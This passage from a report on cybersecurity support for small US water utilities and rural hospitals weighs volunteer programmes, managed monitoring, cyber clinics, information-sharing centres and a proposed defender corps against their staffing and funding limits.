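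The scheme has reached 21 of America's roughly 50,000 community water systems. In August it was still working with six of them, partly because most of the visits were for a particular problem. The volunteers stay available by telephone. But some utilities dropped out because lead pipes or chemical pollution took up their time. The help can also spread, as when Johnson learned to set up multi-factor authentication from her volunteer and then showed officials from neighbouring towns how to do it.

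On 7 August, Franklin and the rural water association added a service that requires less of each utility. SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026) describes it as managed security for utilities that have no security staff. Franklin pays five security companies to monitor the networks of utilities that serve fewer than 10,000 people. Such utilities make up over 90 per cent of community water systems. When a company spots an attack or a flaw, it sends the utility a report, and the utility can fix the problem itself or ask for a volunteer.

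This arrangement avoids the puppy problem fairly well, because someone else pays for the analysts and volunteers connect the equipment. But the utility still has to act on the reports it receives. Braun told Cybersecurity Dive about a utility with two employees, one of whom also organised the town's Fourth of July parade, and said there was "nobody to go do anything" with the alerts. Grants cover the current operation, but he wants to add tens of thousands of utilities and expects that the federal government would have to pay for that.

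A pilot by the Cyber Readiness Institute, a non-profit that trains small organisations, came closest to a trial of free help. With sponsorship from Microsoft, it offered utilities a free course and a free personal coach, and hoped for up to 200 participants. According to the institute's *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*, 113 expressed interest, 72 started and 43 finished. The course was supposed to take about six weeks, but most participants needed much longer. When asked what might stop them from acting on the training, participants cited a lack of security staff 26 times, a lack of money 24 times and a lack of guidance 13 times.

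The institute's figures don't support its conclusion that coaches made the difference. It reports that 76.7 per cent of the utilities with a coach finished and 23.3 per cent of those without. But 60 of the 72 utilities had a coach, and 76.7 per cent of 60 is 46, more than the 43 that finished in total. The two percentages add up to 100, so they are probably shares of the 43 finishers, or 33 with a coach and ten without. If so, 55 per cent of the coached utilities finished, against ten of the 12 without a coach. That doesn't show that coaches do harm, since a utility that declines a coach is probably more confident to begin with.

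Who invited the utility seems to have mattered more. Over half of the utilities that joined through a water association finished, compared with a third of the others. Small utilities have good reason to be wary of free help from strangers, and AI developers are strangers to most of them.

### Rural hospitals, student clinics and information-sharing centres

Microsoft's programme for rural hospitals is larger. It provides free security assessments and training, and discounts of 60 to 75 per cent on many products. The American Hospital Association's *Microsoft Plan to Help Rural Care Facilities Improve Cybersecurity Gains Traction* (2025) reported more than 700 participants in July 2025, about a third of the country's rural hospitals. Some of them may only have registered. *The rural hospital cybersecurity landscape* (Burchfield, Clark and Kreofsky, 2025), a Microsoft paper, reported that in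 February 2025 more than 550 hospitals had registered and more than 375 were taking part, but Microsoft's accompanying post counted all of them as participating.

The assessments found that only 43 per cent of the hospitals scanned regularly for flaws or patched in time, according to teiss' *Microsoft*. The Record's *Rural hospitals in US need to invest at least $70 million* reports that Microsoft put the cost of dealing with basic risks at 30,000 to 40,000 dollars per hospital, or 70 to 75 million dollars for all of them. Microsoft sells many of the products these hospitals would buy, so its estimate isn't neutral. But even 40,000 dollars would pay for only 40 days of skilled work at 1,000 dollars a day, with nothing left for equipment.

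Sky Lakes Medical Center, a 90-bed hospital in rural Oregon, refused to pay a ransom after a cyberattack in 2020. It lost normal operations for 28 days, had to rebuild or replace 2,500 computers and spent 10 million dollars. Microsoft's programme for rural hospitals included free security updates for Windows 10, but only until 14 October 2026 and for at most 250 devices per hospital, according to the National Rural Health Association's *700 rural hospitals and counting* (2025). That limit is a tenth of the number of computers Sky Lakes had to rebuild or replace. Unless Microsoft has extended the offer, any hospital that still runs Windows 10 now has to pay for updates, replace the computers or leave them unpatched.

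University cyber clinics send supervised students to organisations that can't afford consultants. In 2025 the clinics in one consortium helped 713 organisations and trained 2,238 students, according to Claremont Graduate University (2026). Nearly half of the organisations were in critical sectors such as local government, health care, utilities and schools. By June 2026 the consortium had grown to more than 60 clinics in eight countries. Inland Cyber Defense Clinic's *Celebrating 5 Years of Collective Impact* (2026) gives a five-year total of more than 900 organisations helped, so most of this work is recent. The students mainly assess risks, write policies and plans, and train staff. This is useful to a town hall that has never had a plan, but the students move on, so somebody else has to install later patches.

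Information-sharing centres reach operators more cheaply. WaterISAC, the centre for the water sector, passed on CISA's July alert the day after it came out. MS-ISAC, which has lost its federal agreement, does similar work for public bodies and also gives hands-on help. Government help may shrink further. According to Hinchman, the cuts proposed for CISA in 2027 would take about 42 per cent of its budget for infrastructure assessments and about 65 per cent of its budget for work with operators. Nobody can say precisely what the alerts achieve, because the water sector's last full survey of its security practices dates from 2021. Its organisers collected answers for a new one until December 2025.

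### What a corps of defenders would take

To address the staffing problem, Fowler proposes an "AI Defense Corps" of trained people, alongside subsidised tools and programmes that help operators to use them. IANS gives no size, employer or budget for the corps. As a rough estimate, giving ten days of a specialist's time a year to each of the 45,000 or so community water systems that serve fewer than 10,000 people would take 1,800 people working 250 days each. At 1,000 dollars a day, this would cost 450 million dollars, less than half the face value of OpenAI's commitment to defenders. The estimate excludes training, travel and new equipment, and it does not cover hospitals or local governments.

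Recruiting 1,800 suitable people would be difficult, since they would have to understand both computer networks and pumps. It would be cheaper to start by training people the utilities already know. The Department of Agriculture's Circuit Rider programme sends specialists to rural water systems to help with technical problems. A bill introduced in March 2025 would add cybersecurity to their work, and in 2026 the American Water Works Association was still urging Congress to advance it. The Cyber Readiness Institute also favours this approach because the relationships already exist.

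A corps can reduce how much of the operator's own time a repair takes, but it can't eliminate the need for that time. In the invented town, the worker would only have to show a visiting specialist where the equipment is, agree on a night for the work and stand by the pump. If those tasks took 12 hours, the work would take six weeks instead of 27. The town would still have to find separate money to replace a controller that no longer gets updates.
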